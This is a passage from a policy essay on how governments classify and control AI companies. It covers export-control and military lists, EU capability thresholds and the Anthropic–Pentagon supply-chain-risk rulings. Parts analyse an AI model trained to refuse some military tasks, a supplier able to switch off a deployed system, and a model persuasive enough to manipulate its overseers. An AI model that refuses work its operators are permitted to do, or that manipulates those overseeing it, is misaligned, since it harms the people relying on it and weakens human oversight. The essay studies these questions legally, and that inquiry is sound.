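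Sanders has a better answer to the charge of leniency, because he wants the public's votes to restrain the companies. But his commission would have its own conflict of interest, since blocking a profitable model would also cut the payment to every American. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* reports that the seven commissioners would have "sweeping influence" over AI and the wider economy. The president would choose them from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. This would give voters an indirect say, which they don't have over a company's board, but it would also give a president with a friendly Senate considerable influence over half the votes in the industry.

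David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Other critics worry about bailouts. If the government would lose money when an AI company failed, lenders may expect a rescue and finance projects they would otherwise refuse. Sanders's bill would ban the fund from bailing out AI companies, but a later Congress could use other money. The problem is milder if the shares are donated rather than purchased, because taxpayers would have paid nothing for them. Even without owning shares, a government might rescue a company that its armed forces relied on.

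### A government-led superintelligence project

Harris and Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They concluded that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier company. American advances could therefore strengthen China's armed forces before they strengthened America's, and faster private development would make this worse. Outsiders cannot easily check much of the evidence, because it comes from unnamed insiders and parts of the published report are blacked out.

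The proposed project would build a new data centre in a remote area, designed for security from the start. It would also run offensive operations to disrupt rival projects abroad. The Department of Energy would probably supervise it because the department has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security.

They don't want the department to run the project, though. Most of the specialists they asked, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could manage such fast-moving work day to day. The companies would keep doing the research in a public-private partnership, while the government oversaw security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

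This arrangement also partly addresses the worry that researchers would leave, since they could keep their private employers and salaries. But according to the report itself, Chinese nationals make up a large share of the researchers at American frontier companies, so strict vetting would probably remove some of the people the project needed.

Most of the money would also be private. Large cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. Harris and Harris think the project would cost significantly more than that each year. They would let investors earn returns from any models that the project could sell safely, and have the government pay for the security and oversight that investors won't fund.

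China would notice a project on this scale because it would use too much electricity to hide, and Beijing might respond by speeding up its own work or trying sabotage. The Cairo Review describes a similar danger in milder measures, because each country tends to interpret the other's control over its AI companies as preparation for war. Harris and Harris reply that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke China too. This is plausible, but a state project with an offensive arm would make it much harder for Beijing to assume peaceful intentions.

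The most serious objection is that a government could misuse the AI it controlled. Anthropic was able to refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. In a state project, the government would be both developer and buyer, so nobody outside it could refuse. Supporters of state control answer that company executives can misuse AI too, and that voters cannot remove them. But executives do not command police forces or armies, and as long as there are several companies, no single one has all the most powerful models.

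Harris and Harris want safeguards like those for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or small group could use the technology unchecked. If a model became persuasive enough to manipulate people, nobody would be allowed to question it alone. Overseers would talk to researchers directly, and staff would have both legal protection and a duty to report problems. These are sensible precautions against a rogue official, but they offer less protection against an elected leadership that appoints the overseers and wants to misuse the system.

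### A multinational project

Shared control could make that kind of misuse harder. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources, build frontier models together. They worry mainly about dependence on American or Chinese models. A country that relies on those models can lose access to them, as foreign users of two Anthropic models did in June 2026. A country that avoids them may fall behind.

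They prefer a joint project to separate national champions because the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people later use it. If ten countries each trained their own model, together they would pay that cost ten times. They project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion.

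The partnership's weak point is computing power. The memo estimates that in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, against 1,079,000 for the United States. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but American companies are building too, so the gap may not narrow. Abecassis and colleagues answer that the partnership needn't match American spending, and point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money.

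They are also hopeful about talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have already moved to American companies, so the partnership would have to persuade many of them to leave. Good salaries and a public purpose might attract some.

The memo cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus as precedents. Both show that governments can build advanced technology together, but neither had to settle who may use a shared system for spying or war. If every member had a veto over such uses, one government could deny the model to another's armed forces. The Pentagon objected when a company did this. Without vetoes, each member could use the model against its own citizens, and the partnership would lose its main advantage over a national project.

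## The criteria governments use to classify AI companies

All four positions assume that officials can tell which companies deserve support and which need restraint. Officials judge this by who owns or controls a company, how it has behaved, what its models can do, and how much the state depends on it. These criteria often conflict. For example, a company with a clean record may have its headquarters in a hostile country, or a supplier the army can't replace may have broken the law.

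### Ownership and control

One of the simplest ownership tests took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips without importing them by renting them in data centres outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule, now requires exporters to get a licence before sending such chips to a data centre that they know will supply a lot of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in," Macau or a listed group of countries that includes China.

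Commerce decides each application case by case, and exporters and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The test depends on where the customer has its headquarters and requires no evidence of wrongdoing. A refused applicant can appeal within the department. Commerce exempted commercial recommender systems, so a Chinese retailer can still rent the chips to suggest products to its shoppers.

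The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which Congress required in section 1260H of a 2021 defence law, has a looser test. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a company qualifies if it is owned by, controlled by or "affiliated with" Chinese military or security bodies. It also qualifies if the Pentagon considers it a "military-civil fusion" contributor to China's defence industry. Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of putting civilian technology to military use, and this criterion can cover a company with no military owner. NPR's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* noted that the list now includes well-known companies that the Chinese state does not own.

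A listed company must also operate in the United States, directly or indirectly. In June 2026 the Pentagon removed ten companies because they did not operate there, so removal doesn't mean a company has cut its military ties. Steve Feinberg, the deputy head of the Pentagon, made that month's decisions, which brought the list to 188 companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026).

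At first, a listing did little more than harm a company's reputation. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from signing or renewing contracts with listed companies. From 30 June 2027, it also may not buy goods or services that include those of listed companies, though the ban exempts components.

Listed companies can sue. In June 2026 WilmerHale wrote that the Pentagon had so far defended the list successfully, because courts generally defer to agencies in such cases. In *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, Baptista and Chen (2026) report that the Pentagon has since had some setbacks. In August an appeals court found merit in the drone maker DJI's argument that the unclassified evidence did not show that it contributed to China's defence industry, and ordered a lower court to reconsider the case. The same month, a federal court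 temporarily blocked the listing of the biotech company WuXi AppTec.

### Conduct

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies and other organisations that American exporters may not supply without a licence. According to the January 2025 notice that listed the Chinese AI developer Zhipu (Federal Register, 2025), officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The requirement for facts is fairly strict, but "foreign policy interests" could cover almost anything.

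A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which companies to list. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list. Companies get no advance notice. A listed company can ask the committee to remove it, but the export control law rules out most ordinary court review.

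Officials can list an AI company without publishing much evidence, as they did with Zhipu, also known as Z.AI. The Commerce Department listed ten Zhipu entities because they advanced China's "military modernization through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". The department named no military customer or project in its notice. The government may have detailed classified evidence, but outsiders can't tell whether it met its own standard.

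Zhipu said its addition to the US entity list would not have a big effect on its business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) described the company's closeness to the Chinese government as both an advantage and a liability, since the listing was likely to hurt its partnerships abroad.

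In the same notice, Commerce removed three Indian nuclear organisations from the list, partly to help the United States and India cooperate on energy. The Entity List is therefore also a diplomatic tool, and a company's place on it can depend on its country's relations with Washington as well as on what the company has done.

### Capability

The European Union's AI Act applies to a model regardless of its developer's nationality or record. A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations qualifies.

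The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, and may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission decides, and it can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as test results and the number of users. A developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. If the Commission designated a model below the threshold, its developer can also ask for a reassessment after six months. Designation does not ban the model, but the developer must test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026.

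DeepSeek's V3 shows why the EU allows designation below the threshold. When it was released in December 2024, it competed with the best American models, but it was trained with only about a third of the threshold amount of computation. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and that the model used 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the total was about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

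Sexton notes that the California and New York laws give officials no comparable power to designate smaller models. A computing threshold may also cover too many models as computing gets cheaper. Sexton cites a projection that by 2030, 357 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations and 239 will exceed the 10²⁶ threshold in the two state laws. Trump's June 2026 order avoids this problem by relying on tests of hacking ability instead.

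### Dependence and the Qualcomm case

Governments may protect a company because they would struggle without it. US law on foreign investment reflects this concern. The president may block a takeover if there is "credible evidence" that the foreign buyer "might take action that threatens to impair the national security". One factor the president may consider is "domestic production needed for projected national defense requirements". The government's dependence on the target company can therefore decide the outcome of a review, even though it is the buyer's nationality that triggers one.

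The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investments in American companies and can impose conditions on them. Only the president can block a deal. Courts may not review the president's decision, though an appeals court ruled in 2014 that the companies must be able to see and answer the unclassified evidence. Since 2018, the law has also covered some minority investments in companies with critical technologies or sensitive personal data. A foreign fund that bought 5% of an American AI company and received a board seat could therefore face a review.

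Qualcomm used this law in January 2018 to ask the committee to examine a hostile bid from Broadcom, a chipmaker then based in Singapore. The committee mainly feared that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research to raise short-term profits. That would have weakened the leading American company in setting 5G standards and helped Huawei. Officials also valued Qualcomm as a trusted supplier to national security programmes.

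Trump blocked Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm in March. Broadcom was already moving its headquarters to the United States and finished within weeks. If it had finished earlier, the law probably would not have covered the bid, even though Broadcom's plans for Qualcomm's research would have been the same.

The Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, had sued Qualcomm in 2017 for abusing its power in the market for phone chips. A judge ruled against Qualcomm in 2019. The Justice Department, with support from the Pentagon, urged the courts not to enforce the judge's remedies while Qualcomm appealed. Its argument was similar to one the government had used to protect Qualcomm from a takeover, which was partly that the government depended on the company. Qualcomm won its appeal in 2020.

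### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

Governments began restricting DeepSeek soon after its models became famous in January 2025. Taiwan and Australia banned its products from government systems, and Texas banned them from state devices. Australia's order cited an "unacceptable level of security risk". Italy's data protection authority blocked the app because DeepSeek had not adequately explained how it handled personal data. South Korea suspended new downloads in February and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms.

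The measures against DeepSeek rested on different tests. South Korea objected to something DeepSeek could fix, while a ban based on Chinese control over users' data could last as long as the company remained Chinese. The case for a ban is stronger for DeepSeek's app than for its open-weight models, because an agency can run those models on its own computers without sending any data to China, though it might still worry about flaws in them.

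The United States has been slow to act on its accusations against DeepSeek. In 2025, a senior State Department official said the company had supported China's military and intelligence services and had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies. That year, the committee that controls the Entity List approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies. Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) found that the Commerce Department had not published the additions by June 2026. According to its sources, the official in charge of export controls wanted to avoid increasing tension with Beijing.

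In November 2025, during a trade truce with China, Commerce also suspended a rule that would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension until 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that China extended a suspension of its own restrictions on certain American companies by two months from 10 November and linked the extension to trade talks. Both governments seem willing to trade away restrictions that they justify on security grounds.

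Alibaba's listing as a Chinese military company was similarly uneven. In February 2026, the Pentagon posted a list that included Alibaba, then withdrew the list within minutes without explanation. It listed the company again in June, a few weeks after Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. Baidu was also added, and Tencent was already listed, so the list now includes what Fortune (2026) called three of China's most prominent AI champions.

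Alibaba denies any military ties and is suing to get off the list. On 26 October it won an injunction against a related rule, under which companies could lose Pentagon contracts for using lobbyists who also worked for Alibaba. The ruling made it easier for Alibaba to hire lobbyists but left it on the list.

In late November the US Commerce Department added Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, to the Entity List, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). It cited a "significant risk" that Apex and six other companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the department did not say in its notice that any of them had done so.

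In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, said that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had carried out large-scale "distillation" of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. A White House official also said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

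Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar accusations against other Chinese developers, including DeepSeek. American companies are well placed to notice distillation because they can see who is using their models. But they also compete with the companies they accuse, just as Nvidia has a financial interest in selling more chips. Before listing a company based on such claims, officials should have someone independent check the records. They should also decide whether breaking a company's terms of use is a security matter or just a commercial dispute.

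Moonshot was not among the Pentagon's June additions or Commerce's November ones, but the November chip rule still affects it because its headquarters are in China. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it usually puts out a major release every six months, and that losing all overseas computing power could stretch this to a year or more (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). The ownership test could therefore hurt Moonshot badly even if nobody proves the accusations against it.

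### Huawei at home and abroad

Huawei makes telecoms equipment, AI chips and AI models. China's state banks lent money to its foreign customers, and Beijing wants Huawei's chips to replace Nvidia's. Qualities such as its size, Chinese control and importance to communications networks make it a champion in China and also make it look dangerous to the US government.

Washington has used several tests against Huawei. The Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List in May 2019 for its alleged conduct, citing criminal charges that it had violated sanctions on Iran, which Huawei denied. Critics also pointed to a Chinese law that requires companies to assist state intelligence work. That law applies to private companies too, so Huawei's claim that it is owned by its employees doesn't answer this concern.

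Britain looked more closely at Huawei's products. A centre there had been examining them for years, and in 2019 its oversight board reported serious engineering defects but did not attribute them to Chinese state interference. In January 2020 the government called Huawei a "high-risk vendor" and limited its role in 5G networks without excluding it.

In July 2020, Britain ordered operators to remove all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The United States had cut Huawei off from important chip technology, and British officials no longer thought they could vouch for products built with replacement parts. The American restrictions had made Huawei a riskier supplier even though its ownership had not changed. Labeling a company a threat can therefore create some of the evidence that other governments later use.

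### How governments choose champions

Governments usually need written grounds to restrict a company, because the company may sue. They can be much less formal about supporting one, since competitors that don't receive the support often have no legal right to challenge the decision. The American AI export programme, for instance, leaves the choice of proposals to officials.

Domestic ownership is the clearest criterion, and the November chip rule uses it explicitly. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an American ultimate parent, if they meet reporting requirements. OpenAI could therefore equip a data centre in Brazil without the licence that Mistral, a French company, would need.

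Governments also consider size, partly because large companies can deliver more. In 2017 China's science ministry chose four established companies to lead national AI projects: Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition firm iFlytek. Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek did not yet exist, so a policy of backing the biggest companies of 2017 would have missed three of today's best-known Chinese developers.

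Political alignment is harder to prove as a criterion, because officials rarely admit to using it. The Pentagon's July 2025 awards are evidence against a simple loyalty test. xAI won an award weeks after its owner, Elon Musk, fell out publicly with Trump, and Anthropic won one although Amodei had opposed the administration's position on state AI laws. But that same month, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The standards apply to every supplier, but officials could interpret them to favour models whose answers they like.

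The table applies the four tests to the main companies. A dash means the test played no clear part in the measures described here.

| Company | Ownership or control | Conduct | Capability | State dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Chinese, so the November chip rule applies | On the Entity List since January 2025 for aiding military modernisation | — | — |
| DeepSeek | Chinese, so the chip rule applies | Entity List entry approved but unpublished as of June 2026 | V3 used about a third of the EU's threshold | — |
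| Alibaba | Chinese, so the chip rule applies; challenging its place on the Pentagon's list | Singapore subsidiary on the Entity List over a risk of chip diversion | — | — |
| Moonshot | Chinese, so the chip rule applies | Accused of distillation and using banned chips | — | — |
| Huawei | Chinese, and subject to Chinese intelligence law | On the Entity List since 2019, over alleged sanctions violations | — | Britain feared relying on it for 5G |
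| Qualcomm | American, with a foreign bidder | Competition lawsuit, which it eventually won | — | Protected for its role in 5G and defence |
| Anthropic | American, so exempt from the new licences for five countries | Two supply chain designations, still in dispute | Temporary limit on foreign access to two models | The NSA reportedly deployed Mythos despite the designations |

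## Does a security threat require hostile intent? The Anthropic rulings

A supplier that secretly plants a flaw in a weapons system is clearly a security threat, but it is less clear whether a supplier that openly refuses to let its product do certain things is one too. Two American courts considered this question in Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the Pentagon needed some reason to expect sabotage and had none. In September, two of three judges on the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that it needed no such reason. The courts applied different laws to the same events, so they disagreed partly because Congress worded those laws differently.

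### From two refusals to two designations

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. For about two years the Pentagon accepted terms that prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. During that time the Pentagon also helped certify Claude at the highest levels of cloud security for unclassified work.

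The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In a January email to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, Dario Amodei presented the remaining limits as a judgement about how Claude behaves, and said he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. But the company also held that giving up the limits would betray the purpose its founders created it for. Its objection was therefore partly technical and partly moral, so the Pentagon had reason to doubt that a more reliable model would end the dispute.

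On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept or face either a designation or an order to supply Claude without limits. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products came the next afternoon and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for unrelated work such as payroll.

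Agencies with no part in the dispute obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked Claude the same day. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it.

The formal paperwork came later, with a memo from Michael on Monday 2 March and determinations that Hegseth signed under two laws on 3 March. The determinations applied to all Anthropic's affiliates, products and services, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Willkie Farr & Gallagher's client note *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026) found no earlier case of the Pentagon using one of these laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, against an American company. It named Huawei and the Russian security company Kaspersky as previous targets.

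### Two statutes and two courts

Section 3252 dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global market for computer parts would let enemies tamper with military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Congress passed the other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, in 2018 as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The two laws define supply chain risk similarly, but the differences mattered in court.

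| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The defence secretary | The head of an agency |
| Whose actions create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its use | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use |
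| Supplier's right to respond | Congress did not require a hearing before the decision | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent security interest requires immediate action |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit to review decisions under Section 4713, so Anthropic had to challenge the two designations separately. It filed both challenges on 9 March, one in the D.C. Circuit and the other in Lin's court. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. The law firm Jones Walker pointed out that this was commonly misunderstood as overruling Lin, who had blocked the other designation two weeks earlier. The government appealed Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal at both sides' request while they waited for the D.C.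 Circuit to rule.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Michael had argued in his memo that Anthropic met the definition in Section 3252 simply by insisting on its terms, because they would give the company an "operational veto". Lin disagreed, concluding that Congress meant covert acts and hacks by an adversary, not an open argument over a contract. If a supplier became a potential adversary whenever it asked awkward questions or stubbornly insisted on its terms, the secretary could designate almost any company he found difficult.

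The government also argued that a company so hostile in public might resort to sabotage if it didn't get its way, perhaps by delivering a new version of Claude with hidden flaws. The two sides had negotiated cordially for months, and Lin found nothing to support this claim. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect, so its only remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was distrust of the company.

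Lin described the evidence as "slim". The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who oversaw research and was negotiating with Anthropic. He explained that his office had taken over assessments of AI suppliers in a reorganisation, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation. The secretary must also tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. Hegseth did not discuss any in the six identical notices he sent.

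Under Section 3252, a supplier gets no hearing before the decision, so these internal checks are its main protection against a mistake.

#### Retaliation and due process

Anthropic also argued that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for speaking publicly. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly.

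Lin found for Anthropic, partly because the government acted one day after Amodei's public statement. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hegseth had set the deadline before Amodei made that statement. Since January, Hegseth had also required every AI contract to allow any lawful use, which could explain why the Pentagon rejected limits it had accepted for two years. But Lin noted that nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply chain concern until the press was covering the dispute.

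Officials' written statements are better evidence of retaliation. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had risen. The breadth of the measures also supports Lin, since a fear of sabotaged military systems doesn't explain a ban at the Office of Personnel Management. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff's (2026) live blog of the 30 July hearing, shows that Lin's questions went well beyond this contract. Lin notes in her ruling that the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

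On due process, Lin held that the government should have told Anthropic about its concerns and let the company answer before acting. She relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier, which required similar notice for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before the Pentagon labelled it a Chinese military company. With notice, Anthropic could quickly have explained that it had no access to models running on Pentagon systems, which would have answered Michael's main fear.

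But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had no power to issue his order at all, and she left the Pentagon free to use ordinary procurement to stop buying Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more reluctant to interfere with the Pentagon. In its April order, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a good reason for the Pentagon to test models carefully, but it cannot justify excluding only Anthropic's models, because every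 company's models are unpredictable.

Katsas's September opinion for the D.C. Circuit, which Rao joined, relied on Anthropic's own conduct, including the refusals it trains into Claude. A recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as needed.

Lin had given a quite different account of that last episode, which began when an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier a question. She noted that nobody had recorded whether the concern was about reliability, law or ethics, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection. The two accounts are partly compatible, because officials could have remained uneasy after Amodei reassured them. But a question that the company's chief executive had already answered is weak evidence that Claude would fail in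 the next operation.

#### "Manipulate" and "deny"

The two sides disagreed most about whether someone can "manipulate" a product without bad intentions. Anthropic argued that Congress wanted to stop hostile states and other bad actors. CCIA reports that the majority instead took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow".

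Under these meanings, the argument is that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design so as to deny a use, because it trains Claude in a way that leads it to decline some requests. Its motive, whether malice, caution or conscience, makes no difference, because the majority asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Using the same rules of interpretation and the law's legislative history, she concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also objected that, under the majority's definition, a supplier willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable is certain to manipulate the product, not just at risk of doing so.

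The wording partly supports each side. Congress wrote "any person" in Section 4713 where it had written "an adversary" in Section 3252, which helps the majority. It also attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which may imply that the other items don't require malice. In Henderson's favor, "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and people usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the examples before it. For example, a rule that guests may not "steal, smash or otherwise handle" the china does not forbid passing a plate at dinner.

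Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it wanted the law to address. The majority's definition of "manipulate" is also so broad that it covers nearly everything a manufacturer does, since designing any product means skilfully arranging it. The word "deny" narrows this only a little. Under these definitions, a manufacturer that designs a program licensed for 500 employees to block the 501st from logging in has manipulated the program to deny a use.

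Congress put other limits in Section 4713. The agency head must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. These limits offer suppliers little protection if judges mostly accept the agency's word. Close review would reduce the harm from a broad definition, because an agency could not justify excluding a supplier over a licence for 500 users.

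#### How much to trust the Pentagon

The majority said that courts owe "more deference" to the Pentagon on national security assessments. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference, but held that no amount of deference could justify a decision without a factual basis.

Tuli (2026), in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, argued before either ruling that courts must separate genuine security judgements from pretextual ones. The principle is sensible but gives mixed results here. Officers know far better than judges what happens when a tool refuses an order in combat, and a court should hesitate to tell them the danger is small. However, the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model was about technology, and the Pentagon had to abandon it. A court also has less expertise to defer to when the contract's negotiator writes the assessment, after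 his superior has announced the conclusion, than when intelligence staff write it.

The D.C. Circuit rejected both of Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that officials considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. It also held that the Pentagon had promptly explained the exclusion and then given Anthropic a fair chance to contest it.

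These findings are harder to reconcile with Lin's than the statutory ones. Congress can require an adversary in one law and not in another, but the government either punished Anthropic for its speech or it didn't. One possible explanation is that Lin was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, which were much broader and more openly hostile than the Section 4713 decision. The findings on notice differ partly because Section 4713 has an exception for urgent cases. Lin had seen no urgency, because the Pentagon itself decided when to put a new version of Claude into use.

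### Five suppliers under three readings

Neither court had to decide most of the cases in this table, but the reasoning in each opinion suggests the likely answers.

| Supplier | Section 3252, as Lin read it | Section 4713, as the majority read it | Section 4713, as Henderson read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign agent hides malicious code in a product | A risk | A risk | A risk |
| A company forbids some uses in its contract but has no technical means of stopping them | Not a risk | Doubtful | Not a risk |
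| A company openly trains its product to refuse some tasks | Not a risk | A risk | Not a risk |
| A company could switch off a system in use but gives no sign that it would | Not a risk | Possibly a risk | Not a risk |
| A company openly warns that it will switch off a system in use if the military crosses a line | Unclear | A risk | Probably not, because it deceives nobody |

Congress most obviously had foreign saboteurs in mind, and nobody in the litigation disputed that the government may exclude them as suppliers.

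An open contract limit is a harder case. If the supplier cannot enforce the limit technically, the product works as well for a forbidden mission as for a permitted one. The supplier can only complain or sue, which might embarrass the Pentagon but would not disable anything. Even on the majority's definitions, it is hard to see how such a supplier "denies" a use, unless its contract shows what it will train the next version to refuse. Anthropic's two prohibitions were limits of this kind on the Pentagon's systems, but the majority connected them with the trained restrictions, which can stop a task.

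The main weakness of requiring hostile intent is that a supplier can endanger soldiers without it. A company that openly threatens to switch off a system has told no lies and may have admirable reasons, but soldiers who lose a targeting system during a battle are in the same danger as if an enemy had hacked it. Under Henderson's emphasis on deception, the law would probably not cover this supplier. Thayer, whose brief for the government was described earlier, can fairly say that the armed forces need protection from unreliable suppliers as well as malicious ones.

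They already have some protection, though. A buyer who knows about a threat can refuse the product, demand a copy that the supplier cannot switch off, or write penalties into the contract. None of this is possible when the buyer doesn't know about hidden code, which is a good reason for Congress to give officials special powers against secret threats. Whether a supplier acts openly or secretly may therefore matter more than its motive, since officials can anticipate an honest supplier's dangerous terms and address them in procurement.

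Congress could also let agencies exclude merely unreliable suppliers without using a label that people associate with sabotage. An agency could record that a product does not meet its needs and keep it out of certain systems, including those its contractors build. This would solve the Pentagon's stated problem with subcontractors, and the company would lose some sales without being publicly called an enemy.

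### Can a supplier be both essential and a risk?

On 24 February Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security, and three days later he declared it a supply chain risk. Lin treated this as evidence that the Pentagon did not really believe its accusation. Just Security similarly argued that Hegseth's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months undermined his claim that the risk was real.

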